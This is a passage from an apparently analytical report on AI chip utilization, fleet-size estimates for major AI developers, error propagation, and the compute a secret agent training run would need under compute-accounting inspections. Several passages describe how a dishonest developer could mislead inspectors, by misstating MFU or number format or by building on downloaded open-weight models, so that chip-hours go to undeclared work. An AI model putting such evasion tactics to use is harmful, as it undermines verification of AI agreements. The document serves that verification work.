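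Training in a shorter number format gains much less speed than the chips' rated speeds suggest. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports tests in which 256 GB200s trained DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Each chip did 857 trillion useful operations per second in 16-bit and 1,048 trillion in 8-bit. The rated speed doubled but the measured speed rose by only 22%, so MFU fell from 34% to 21%. An analyst who assumed 40% of the 8-bit rated speed would overestimate the computation by a factor of 1.9.

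The gain is small because a shorter format mainly speeds up matrix multiplication, which takes less than half of DeepSeek-V3's training time. If it took exactly half, doubling its speed would cut the total time by a quarter, a 33% gain in training speed. Converting numbers between formats reduces that gain.

### What pretraining achieves

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, suits AI chips well because all the text is available in advance and the chips can process many tokens (short pieces of text) at once. Even so, recent measurements of how efficiently it uses them vary widely. The last two columns are calculated from rated speeds, except for Beam, where they show the MFU that Reflection AI reports.

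| Model | Chips | Format | Useful operations per chip per second | Share of rated speed in that format | Share of 16-bit rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance models | H100 | 16-bit | 558 trillion | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 320 trillion | 32% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 trillion | 19% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 trillion | 34% | 34% |
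| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 trillion | 21% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 trillion | 25% | 49% |
| Beam, full run at steady speed | 6,144 GB300 | mainly 16-bit | about 470 trillion | 21% | 21% |

The highest MFU in the table, 56%, comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data that used small models by current standards. The paper also compares its training speed with 794.5 trillion operations per second, an estimate of the most an H100 can achieve on matrix multiplication in practice. Utilization is 70% when measured against that limit.

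The other models in the table are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips still have to store every expert and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. Nvidia found that this communication, if unoptimized, can take up to 60% of training time. The experts' matrices are also small, which leaves parts of each chip idle, and some experts get more tokens than others.

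Nvidia's figures are for tuned benchmarks, not complete training runs, and the tests forced an even distribution of tokens among the experts, which removes one of the usual causes of delay. The Beam result in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is better evidence of what a developer achieves over several weeks, although it covers only one company's software and one model.

MFU fell further when Reflection AI continued training Beam on longer texts, to 13.7% with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Some of this drop probably comes from how the company calculates MFU, which leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention was only about 2% of the total arithmetic in pretraining, but its share grows with the length of the text. In Nvidia's tests of Qwen3-235B on GB300s, going from 4,096 to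 131,072 tokens per sequence raised the arithmetic per token about fivefold. An MFU that left out most of that increase would make the chips look much less productive than they were.

Developers also exclude repeated arithmetic from MFU. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The forward pass through the model takes about a third of the training arithmetic, so repeating all of it adds about a third more work. Chips with an MFU of 15% would then do arithmetic at about 20% of their rated speed.

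### Text generation and reinforcement learning

A chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The model can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic. But it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again, along with stored data about the conversation.

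Epoch AI estimated how much of their arithmetic capacity chips use when a rack of 72 GB200s runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. If 100 users each get an answer of 1,000 tokens, reading from memory takes about 920 milliseconds at the rated memory speed. The arithmetic would take about 50 milliseconds, so the chips use at most 5% of their arithmetic capacity. In benchmarks, the memory reached only about 30% of its rated speed, which lowers the share to below 2%. Both percentages are relative to the chips' rated 4-bit and 8-bit speeds, and would be two to four times higher relative to the 16-bit speed.

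Serving more users at once raises utilization, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user. Operators can also use idle arithmetic capacity to process new prompts while the chips generate answers, and a small draft model can propose several tokens for the large model to check at once. Epoch AI estimates that a rack using all these techniques would generate about 400,000 output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, around 60% of what its arithmetic capacity alone would allow. Text generation by itself has a low MFU, but a busy service with long prompts and short answers may have a higher MFU than pretraining.

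Reinforcement learning involves a lot of text generation. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's main reinforcement learning run and devoted about 80% of the resources to generating attempts.

Attempts also vary greatly in length. *RollPacker* (2025) found that the longest response in a batch was typically 25 to 32 times as long as the median one. If a median response takes two minutes, the longest takes about an hour, and in the simplest systems every chip that finishes early has to wait. *DORA* (2026) explains that adding chips doesn't solve this, because more arithmetic capacity can't speed up a response that is waiting for memory.

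Many developers now use asynchronous systems, which train on attempts from slightly older versions of the model while newer attempts are still running. This reduces waiting, but *ReFlow* (2026) reports that such systems still leave chips idle. Training can become unstable if the attempts come from versions that are too old, so there is a limit to how far generation can run ahead of training. The training stage is also inefficient because its batches mix short and very long sequences.

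Published efficiency figures for reinforcement learning are hard to use because they often cover only part of the system. *ThunderSync* (2026), for example, defines an MFU for the training chips alone. If a fifth of a run's chips train at 20% MFU and the rest generate text at 3%, the whole run's MFU is 6.4%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state which phase they measured and whether they are reporting an average or a maximum. Reflection AI gives MFU for Beam's earlier training but not for its reinforcement learning, which used more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining.

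### How often the chips are running a job

In pretraining, a single broken chip can stop thousands of others. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, and the job restarted 103 times, or about once every five hours. After a restart, the job took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete its first new training step. The chips then needed about another 50 minutes to return to 95% of their normal speed. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it had fully recovered.

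Reflection AI reports "goodput", the share of the run's total time spent on training steps that contributed to the final model. Goodput was 77.0% over the whole of pretraining. Better failure detection and other fixes raised it from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps.

Goodput is stricter than occupancy because it counts only the steps that were kept. When a job fails, it restarts from a saved copy and repeats some work, and occupancy counts the chips as busy both times. Reflection AI also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days of the run. If that work kept all the chips busy, occupancy was at least 85%.

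The slow recovery after a restart is easy to miscount. Reflection AI includes it in MFU, which averaged 18% over the run compared with 21% at steady speed. Multiplying goodput by 18% gives 13.9% of rated capacity, while multiplying it by 21% gives 16.2%. Counting the operations directly gives 12.8%. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and a common rule puts training at 6 operations per parameter per token:

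*6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP*

At full rated speed, the 6,144 chips could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 21.9 days. The two methods agree to within about 10%, but few developers publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the check.

Failures during reinforcement learning usually do less damage. In Beam's main run, only about 16% of failures hit the training chips and forced the whole job to restart. Most of the rest interrupted groups of chips that were generating attempts, and the system could replace those groups while the others kept working. Interrupted attempts still had to start again from their original prompts.

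Some chips in a rack may not be used for the main job. Reflection AI assigned 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to its large jobs and kept the other 8 as spares, which ran less important work until a failure required them. Pretraining occupied 96 racks containing 6,912 chips, so someone counting racks from outside would count 12.5% more chips than the job itself used.

There is less evidence about occupancy across a developer's whole fleet. Because user demand varies, a developer needs enough chips for the busiest hours. If average demand were 60% of the peak and no other work filled the gap, those chips would be idle 40% of the time. Large developers can fill quiet hours with research jobs. Reflection AI's scheduling software, for example, pauses or moves less important jobs to make room for urgent ones. The AI companies most short of chips have the strongest reason to fill their quiet hours.

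A leaked figure suggests that efficiency can be very low even at a leading developer. The Information reported in 2026 that SpaceXAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had recently been around 11% on about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. It isn't clear which jobs the figure covers or whether it counts idle chips. If it applies to the whole fleet, an analyst who assumed an MFU of 40% would overestimate SpaceXAI's computation by a factor of about 3.6, even with an exact chip count.

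### How precisely outsiders know a model's training compute

Epoch AI also estimates how much computation went into individual models. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, the researchers prefer to count operations, as in the calculation for Beam. Otherwise, they start from the hardware and assume a value for MFU. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large language models. If the hardware details are also missing, they can infer a rough figure from the model's benchmark scores.

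Each estimate gets one of three labels, which correspond to 90% intervals:

| Label | Error either way | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reports the details, or only the MFU is missing |
| Likely | 10 times | Something else is also unknown, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 times | The training time and hardware come from secondhand reports, as with GPT-4 |

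These labels are deliberately broad. Each one covers a model's training compute, its size and the amount of training data, and reflects whichever of the three is most uncertain. The error in a "Confident" estimate of training compute can therefore be much smaller than a factor of 3.

The usual assumption would overestimate the compute used to pretrain Beam. An analyst who knew only the number of chips and the 21.9 days, and assumed 40% MFU with no interruptions, would get 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.1 times the figure from counting operations, just outside the range for "Confident". It is also just above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks. The true figure for pretraining is about a third of the threshold, although later training added more.

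Developers can make much more accurate estimates because they have their own records. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU's guidelines require developers' estimates to be accurate within 30%. A developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design or estimate it from hardware use. For Beam's pretraining, the results of the two methods differ by much less than 30%.

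### Chip-hours or FLOP

MFU doesn't matter if a developer declares its computing in chip-hours and the analyst estimates its fleet in chip-hours. A job that occupied 10,000 chips for 100 hours used 1 million chip-hours, whether it ran at 10% MFU or 50%. The analyst can subtract those chip-hours from the fleet's total without knowing the job's number format or memory use. If the fleet has different types of chips, the developer and the analyst need to convert chip-hours to H100e-hours in the same way.

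The declaration has to include unproductive time. If Reflection AI declared only the chip-hours that contributed to the final model in pretraining, it would account for about 68% of the hours available in those 96 racks. The other 32% would have gone to spare chips, failures, repeated work and other jobs. An inspector could mistake these hours for a hidden project unless the declaration listed them separately.

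MFU also matters when a developer declares the models it trained. Beam's pretraining took 3.2 million chip-hours. An inspector who knew only that it required 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and assumed 40% MFU without interruptions, would expect about 1 million. The extra 2.2 million chip-hours would look like 4,200 GB300s running other work for 21.9 days, when the training was actually less efficient than the inspector assumed.

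A dishonest developer could exploit the same uncertainty. If it trained a model at 28% of rated capacity but told inspectors it had managed only 14%, it could claim that the training took twice as many chip-hours as it really did, and use half of the claimed hours for undeclared work. Published results range from under 20% to over 50%, so neither figure would look absurd. Inspectors would need logs or a test run on the same hardware to find out which was true.

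Token counts are even harder to convert. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the chips could produce only 500 million per second. The same number of output tokens could therefore take 40 times as many chip-hours. Counting input tokens as well reduces the difference to a factor of about 2.8.

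But some input tokens require very little computation. An AI agent sends its history back to the model at every step, and the server can reuse stored results for the parts already processed. During Beam's reinforcement learning, the server reused stored results for more than 94% of input tokens. Reflection AI found that the remaining new input tokens still outnumbered the generated tokens through much of the run. A useful declaration would have to count new input, reused input and output tokens separately.

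A developer's declaration would also have to state the number format. When Reflection AI served Beam at 50 tokens per second to each user, the 4-bit version produced six times as many tokens per chip as the 16-bit version, and the 8-bit version produced 1.6 times as many. A developer could serve its users with the 4-bit version, tell inspectors it was using the 16-bit one, and have five-sixths of the declared chip-hours left for other work.

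## Combining the errors

Each conversion so far has its own range. Multiplying the central values gives a central estimate, but multiplying all the low ends to get a lower bound and all the high ends to get an upper bound gives a range that is far too wide, because it assumes that every input is wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, and a short rule gives the size of the combined error.

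### The rule

All three methods multiply and divide, and logarithms turn that into adding and subtracting. For the electricity method:

*ln(fleet) = ln(IT power) − ln(IT power per H100e)*

If the analyst's IT power is off by e₁ on this scale and the power per H100e is off by e₂, the fleet estimate is off by e₁ − e₂. The square of that error is:

*(e₁ − e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² − 2e₁e₂*

When the two errors have nothing to do with each other, the last term is positive about as much as it is negative, so it averages out to zero. That leaves the two squares. The square root of the average squared error is the standard deviation, and on a logarithmic scale it is called the log standard deviation, σ. So for any number of independent inputs:

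*σ(fleet)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …*

It makes no difference whether an input multiplies or divides, since the sign only affects the term that averages out.

Analysts usually publish 90% intervals instead of standard deviations. In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center, so the interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide:

*σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29*

For example, an input with an interval of 0.90 to 1.20 has a σ of ln(1.20 ÷ 0.90) ÷ 3.29, or 0.087. The analyst converts σ back to an error factor by calculating e^(1.645σ), which here is 1.15 in either direction.

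The rule squares each σ, so the largest errors dominate. Adding an error of 0.05 to one of 0.20 raises the total only to 0.206. Errors of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5 rather than their sum, 0.7.

### OpenAI's error budget

The table applies the rule to the estimate of OpenAI's fleet based on its disclosed 1.9 GW. The intervals are Epoch AI's, and the last column shows how much each input adds to the sum of squares.

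| Input | 90% interval | σ | Share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip mix (effect on H100e per megawatt) | 0.83 to 1.16 | 0.102 | 38% |
| Non-server equipment | 1.00 to 1.35 | 0.091 | 30% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own total | 0.90 to 1.20 | 0.087 | 28% |
| Small differences in how OpenAI defines IT power | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.030 | 3% |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.011 | under 1% |
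| All five combined | | 0.165 | 100% |

A σ of 0.165 is an error of 1.31 times either way. Eliminating the last two errors entirely would still leave it at 1.31.

Setting every input to its extreme gives 1.70 instead, which would widen the range for OpenAI to between about 1.0 million and 3.0 million H100e. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five inputs are that far off in the same direction is about 1 in 3 million. Other combinations could also produce an error of 1.70, but the chance of an error that large in a given direction is only about 1 in 1,500.

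The interval that Epoch AI publishes for OpenAI implies a σ of 0.170, or a factor of 1.32 either way. The match with 0.165 is partly luck, because the table leaves out the 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 GW was facility power, which should widen the range. The published interval for IT power, 1,441 to 2,291 MW, includes that chance and has a σ of 0.141. Combining it with the errors for non-server equipment and chip mix gives 0.196, or a factor of 1.38 either way, which is noticeably larger than the published error.

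The most likely explanation is that the table counts one error twice. Varying the non-server equipment from 1.00 to 1.35 moves the H100e per megawatt between 0.84 and 1.14 times its central value. Epoch AI attributes almost the same range, 0.83 to 1.16, to the installation delay and its effect on the chip mix. If the second range already includes the first, the total is 0.174, close to the published figure. The chip mix alone would then have a σ of only about 0.045, much smaller than the table implies.

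The estimate for Anthropic is a cleaner test because it has only two main inputs, and Epoch AI publishes an interval for each. The σ is 0.196 for IT power and 0.094 for H100e per megawatt. These combine to 0.217, the same value that the published interval for Anthropic's fleet implies. The rule reproduces the simulation well when the inputs are described correctly.

### From chips to operations

To estimate the number of operations, an analyst also has to choose ranges for occupancy and MFU. Suppose occupancy is between 70% and 95% and MFU at 16-bit rated speed is between 20% and 50%. These ranges are illustrative, though the measurements in the previous section make them reasonable.

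| Input | 90% interval | σ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet | 1.25M to 2.19M H100e | 0.170 |
| Occupancy | 70% to 95% | 0.093 |
| MFU | 20% to 50% | 0.279 |
| Operations performed | | 0.339 |

The error is now a factor of 1.75 in either direction. If we take the middle of each range, OpenAI's fleet would have done about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP a day at the end of 2025, with an interval from 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^25.

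MFU accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of squares, so an exact count of OpenAI's chips would reduce the error only from a factor of 1.75 to 1.62. The MFU range may also be too narrow. Widening it to 11–56%, to include the leaked SpaceXAI figure and the best pretraining result, raises the error for operations to a factor of 2.4 in either direction.

Jobs at one company share software, hardware and engineers, so their MFU errors are probably related. If the developer's training code is inefficient, it is probably inefficient in most of its runs. A low MFU in one job may still offset a high MFU in another, but this narrows the range less than it would if the errors were unrelated. If four equal parts of the fleet had unrelated MFU errors of the size in the table, the error in their average would be half as large, and the total error would fall to a factor of about 1.5 either way.

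### When the errors are related

The rule in its simple form is only valid for independent errors. The general version for two inputs that multiply is:

*σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂*

The correlation, ρ, is 0 for unrelated errors, 1 for errors that always move together, and −1 for errors that always move in opposite directions. With a correlation of 1, the errors add. An error of 1.70 for OpenAI would therefore be correct if all five errors in the table had a single cause that pushed the estimate in the same direction each time.

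Google's fleet shows how much an assumption about correlation can change the result. Epoch AI adds separate estimates of the company's Nvidia chips (1.24 million H100e) and its TPUs (3.74 million H100e). The same rule applies to sums if the analyst uses standard deviations in chips instead of logarithms. These are about 190,000 H100e for the Nvidia chips and 440,000 H100e for the TPUs.

| Relationship between the two errors | Error in Google's total |
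|---|---|
| Always opposite (ρ = −1) | 1.09 times |
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 1.17 times |
| Always the same (ρ = 1) | 1.23 times |

Epoch AI samples Google's numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs independently and calls this a simplification. An analyst who overestimates Google's total spending on chips will probably overestimate both numbers. But if the analyst knows the total and is unsure how Google divided it, overestimating Nvidia chips means underestimating TPUs. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

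The researchers set a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in two estimates, DeepMind's share of the chips in Google's cloud business and its share of Google's other chips. This raises the error in DeepMind's overall share from a factor of about 1.35 to about 1.45.

Correlated errors can also help, because they cancel when two estimates are compared. Epoch AI's intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap between 1.25 million and 1.72 million H100e. If the errors were independent, the chance that Anthropic had the larger fleet would be about 8%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be less than 3%. Some correlation is likely because both gigawatt figures come from OpenAI. If OpenAI meant facility power, both fleets are smaller than estimated. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was almost certainly ahead, and notes that OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by 2025.

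### Errors of definition

Some errors don't shrink no matter how many estimates an analyst averages. The clearest example is the omission of the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that counting them would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and 50% at most. Adding 25% to the central estimate gives 2.18 million H100e, almost exactly the top of the published interval, and adding 50% gives 2.61 million, well above it.

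The simulation can't account for this, because the chips are missing from every draw. Comparing the result with a second method wouldn't reveal the omission either, because OpenAI's disclosed power and its reported cloud spending presumably both exclude these chips. The two estimates could match exactly and still be 20% too low for an inspector who wanted the chips included.

Definitions can also change between publications. That same newsletter, from May 2026, said third-party clouds would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total as well. Epoch AI's September estimate already includes the chips in those clouds, at only about 10% of Anthropic's compute, so adding 25% to it would count them twice.

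### Either-or questions

Log standard deviations suit an input that could plausibly fall anywhere in a range, with values near the middle more likely, but not a question with two possible answers. For example, OpenAI's 1.9 GW was either IT power, which implies a fleet of about 1.8 million H100e, or facility power, which implies about 1.3 million.

A simulation can allow for both possibilities, that OpenAI meant IT power or facility power, but the result depends on the probability assigned to each. Raising the probability of facility power from 10% to 50% would lower OpenAI's median to about 1.55 million H100e and the bottom of the interval to about 1.0 million. The new median would be an odd number to compare with a declaration, because it would be too low if OpenAI meant IT power and too high if it meant facility power.

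When the answer to one question changes the estimate a lot, publishing a separate estimate for each possible answer is usually clearer. An inspector could then check which estimate the developer's declaration fits, which they couldn't do with a single error factor of 1.3 or 1.4.

### Ranges set by judgment

If the ranges an analyst supplies are all too narrow, the rule gives a combined range that is too narrow in the same proportion. For example, if each σ behind OpenAI's estimate should be 1.5 times as large, the σ for the fleet should be too, and the error would be a factor of 1.52 either way instead of 1.32.

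Securities filings now allow a test of two of these judgments. For Anthropic's cloud spending, Epoch AI used press reports of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and allowed for an error of about 20% in each. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus put its compute and infrastructure expense at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, which was therefore about $2.4 billion. The press reports were off by about 2% for 2024 and 7% for 2025, even though "compute and infrastructure" may cover more than cloud rental.

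That is a good result, but two figures from one company can't show that the ranges are right in general. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed a month later, and most of its intervals for chip sales allow for errors of only about a factor of 1.5. Leaked accounting figures are probably more reliable than guesses about how Google or Meta divides its hardware.

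### Does a second estimate help?

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the power method gives 1.74 million H100e and the spending method gives 1.64 million. Their σs are 0.170 and 0.228. If the errors were independent, the best way to combine the estimates would be to weight each one by 1/σ²:

*1/σ² = 1/0.170² + 1/0.228²*

The combined σ is 0.136. The estimate would be 1.71 million H100e, with an error of a factor of 1.25 either way, compared with 1.32 for power alone. So even a fully independent second method would reduce the error only modestly, mainly because the spending estimate is less precise than the power estimate.

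The two methods are not fully independent, though. Epoch AI favored the IT-power reading partly because the other reading gives a surprisingly small fleet, and OpenAI's spending may well have shaped how large a fleet the researchers expected. Both starting figures also probably came from inside OpenAI, and the same researchers chose the ranges for both models.

The formula for combining two related estimates is longer:

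*σ² = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)*

If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the combined error is 1.31 times either way. The second estimate would then add almost nothing.

Two independent estimates with errors this large would land within 6% of each other about one time in six, so the agreement could easily be luck. It could also mean that the methods share some assumptions, or that the researchers made the intervals too wide.

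Nvidia's annual report provides a third piece of evidence. According to Epoch AI, it mentions an "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, whose cloud rentals contributed "a meaningful amount of our revenue". Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for naming a big customer, but Nvidia doesn't confirm that it did so here. OpenAI's estimated fleet would be about 13% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That share is consistent with Nvidia's description, but "meaningful" is too vague to narrow the interval.

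### When the methods disagree

The same two methods are further apart for OpenAI a year earlier.

| OpenAI's fleet | From power | From spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.32 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | 1.64M (1.14M–2.41M) | 0.94 |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5 times | 3.2 times | |

A ratio of 1.32 is not alarming, because two independent estimates with errors this large would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time.

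The methods agree about the end of 2025 but give quite different answers about growth. Using spending for the first year and power for the second would give growth of 3.4 times, and the reverse would give 4.3. Using one method for both years is better because some of its errors will cancel. For instance, if OpenAI's figures are for facility power and the PUE was similar in each year, both power estimates are too high but the growth between them is about right.

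The disagreement over Anthropic looks much worse. In 2025 it reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, but according to OpenAI's memo to investors, it had about 74% as much power at the end of the year. Dividing Anthropic's reported spending of $6.8 billion by the 2025 contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour gives 490,000 to 600,000 H100e, about half of the 1.19 million from the power method. That spending would barely pay for the Trainium2 chips at the two Amazon campuses.

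Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations: late growth in Anthropic's capacity, cheaper chips, or differences in power efficiency or accounting. The filings now make it possible to estimate how much each one matters.

Accounting explains a little. With the $7.33 billion from the prospectus, Anthropic spent 45% as much as OpenAI.

Timing explains more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's spending as $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months. Anthropic therefore spent $2.05 billion in the third quarter and about $2.95 billion in the fourth. The fourth quarter made up 40% of its spending for the year. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily at the rate between its 2024 and 2025 totals, it spent about $5.5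 billion in the fourth quarter, or 34% of its 2025 total. On that estimate, Anthropic spent 54% as much as OpenAI that quarter.

Power efficiency makes only a small difference. Anthropic's fleet provides about 3% fewer H100e per megawatt than OpenAI's, and its central estimate in H100e is 68% of OpenAI's.

The remaining gap, between 54% of the spending and 68% of the compute, would close if Anthropic paid about 20% less per H100e-hour than OpenAI did. That seems plausible because much of Anthropic's fleet consists of Trainium2 chips and TPUs. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per chip-hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has similar rated speed. An error in OpenAI's memo could also explain the gap. If Anthropic had paid as much per megawatt as OpenAI, it would have had about 1.0 GW, at the very bottom of the power model's interval.

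The quarterly figures also allow a better estimate of Anthropic's spending at the end of 2025. Its average rate in the fourth quarter was $11.8 billion a year, and the rate on December 31 could have been about $14 billion if spending rose during the quarter as fast as it had from the third quarter to the fourth. At $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, these rates would pay for 840,000 to 1.23 million H100e. Most of this range is below the power method's estimate of 1.19 million, but it is within the published interval, and cheaper chips would raise it.

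An inspector with only the annual bill would have found a discrepancy of about 600,000 H100e between the two methods. Most of the discrepancy came from comparing a whole year's spending with the fleet on the last day of that year.

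## How much compute a secret agent training run would need

An error in a fleet estimate matters if a developer could use that many chips to break its commitment. A developer that has promised to build only tools may already have a model that is intelligent and general but not autonomous. The remaining step is to train the model to pursue long tasks, making plans, using software and correcting its mistakes for hours without a person directing each step.

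The compute needed depends mostly on where the developer starts. The developer could give an existing model a modest amount of agent training, or use as much compute for agent training as developers usually use for pretraining. It could also train a new frontier model from scratch and turn that into an agent, perhaps because inspectors are watching its existing models.

### The reference run

A convenient yardstick is the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP mentioned earlier. An H100 at 40% MFU and 16-bit rated speed does 3.42 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so over the whole run it does:

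*3.42 × 10^19 × 90 = 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP*

Dividing 10^26 FLOP by this number gives about 32,500 H100s, or 70 million chip-hours. The number of chips is proportional to the size of the run, so a 10^27 FLOP run takes about 325,000 H100s and a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 325. Halving the MFU doubles the number of chips needed.

| Size of run | 40% MFU | 20% MFU | 10% MFU | 5% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
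| 10^23 FLOP | 33 | 65 | 130 | 260 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 650 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 6,500 | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 65,000 | 130,000 | 260,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 650,000 | 1.3M | 2.6M |

The columns on the right matter for agents because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on open-source training software, gives enough detail to estimate the MFU of one agent run. The software trained GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, to complete coding tasks at a command line. The run had 100 steps on 64 GB300s, with a median of 263 seconds per step, so it took about 480 chip-hours. Each step trained on 64 sessions of at most 65,536 tokens. At 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, the total for the run is at most 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 3% of what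 the chips could have done in that time at their rated 16-bit speed. This count leaves out attention, which GLM-5.2 computes in a sparse form that takes less compute.

A developer that spread the reference run over a year would need only about 8,000 H100s, though the run would still take 70 million chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme called "compute accounting", under which inspectors would have to account for chip-hours. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The register has to be more complete to rule out a smaller forbidden run.

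Most reports on reinforcement learning give chip-hours, which already include the time chips spent waiting. Dividing chip-hours by 2,160, the number of hours in 90 days, gives the number of chips needed for a 90-day run. Applying a low MFU to that result would count the waiting time twice.

### Agent training on an existing model

The best-documented large example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it with the same kind of reinforcement learning used for agents, although it is not primarily an agent. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) lists 101,000 chip-hours for an experimental version called R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total is 147,000 hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same rated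 speed but slower links between chips. That is equivalent to 68 H100e running for 90 days.

Training aimed specifically at agents can use even less compute. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on 256 H100s in about 16 hours, or 4,096 chip-hours. The GLM-5.2 run trained a much larger model in 480 chip-hours, equivalent to less than one H100 running for 90 days. The model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.56, though *Miles v0.1* cautions that a gain from a single run could be due to chance. The run shows that a small cluster can train a very large model this way, but not that this amount of compute produces a much better agent.

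A fuller effort took a few hundred chips. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect fine-tuned another developer's 106-billion-parameter base model on worked examples, including long sessions of tool use, and then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, web research and other tasks. The work, including several experiments, took two months on 512 H200s, which is equivalent to at most 340 H100e for 90 days.

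The developer could start from an open-weight model instead of training its own base model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, by continuing its pretraining on code and then applying reinforcement learning. Inspectors who tracked only copies of a developer's own models could miss a project built on a downloaded model.

### Agent training at the scale of pretraining

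Frontier developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning than these examples suggest. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used Colossus, then a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It trained the model to use tools such as a code interpreter and a web browser. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

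xAI didn't give the length of the run or the number of FLOP, and "pretraining scale" could describe the number of chips rather than the total computation. If the whole cluster had worked on it for one month, that would equal about 67,000 H100e for 90 days. At 10% MFU, the cluster would have needed about two months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The reference run is therefore a plausible size for this kind of training, but xAI's statement can't confirm it.

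Reflection AI's Beam is smaller, but the figures for its compute are better. Its reinforcement learning took over 6.4 million chip-hours on GB300s. That is equivalent to running more than 7,500 H100s for 90 days, and is over 100 times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning.

### A new model from scratch

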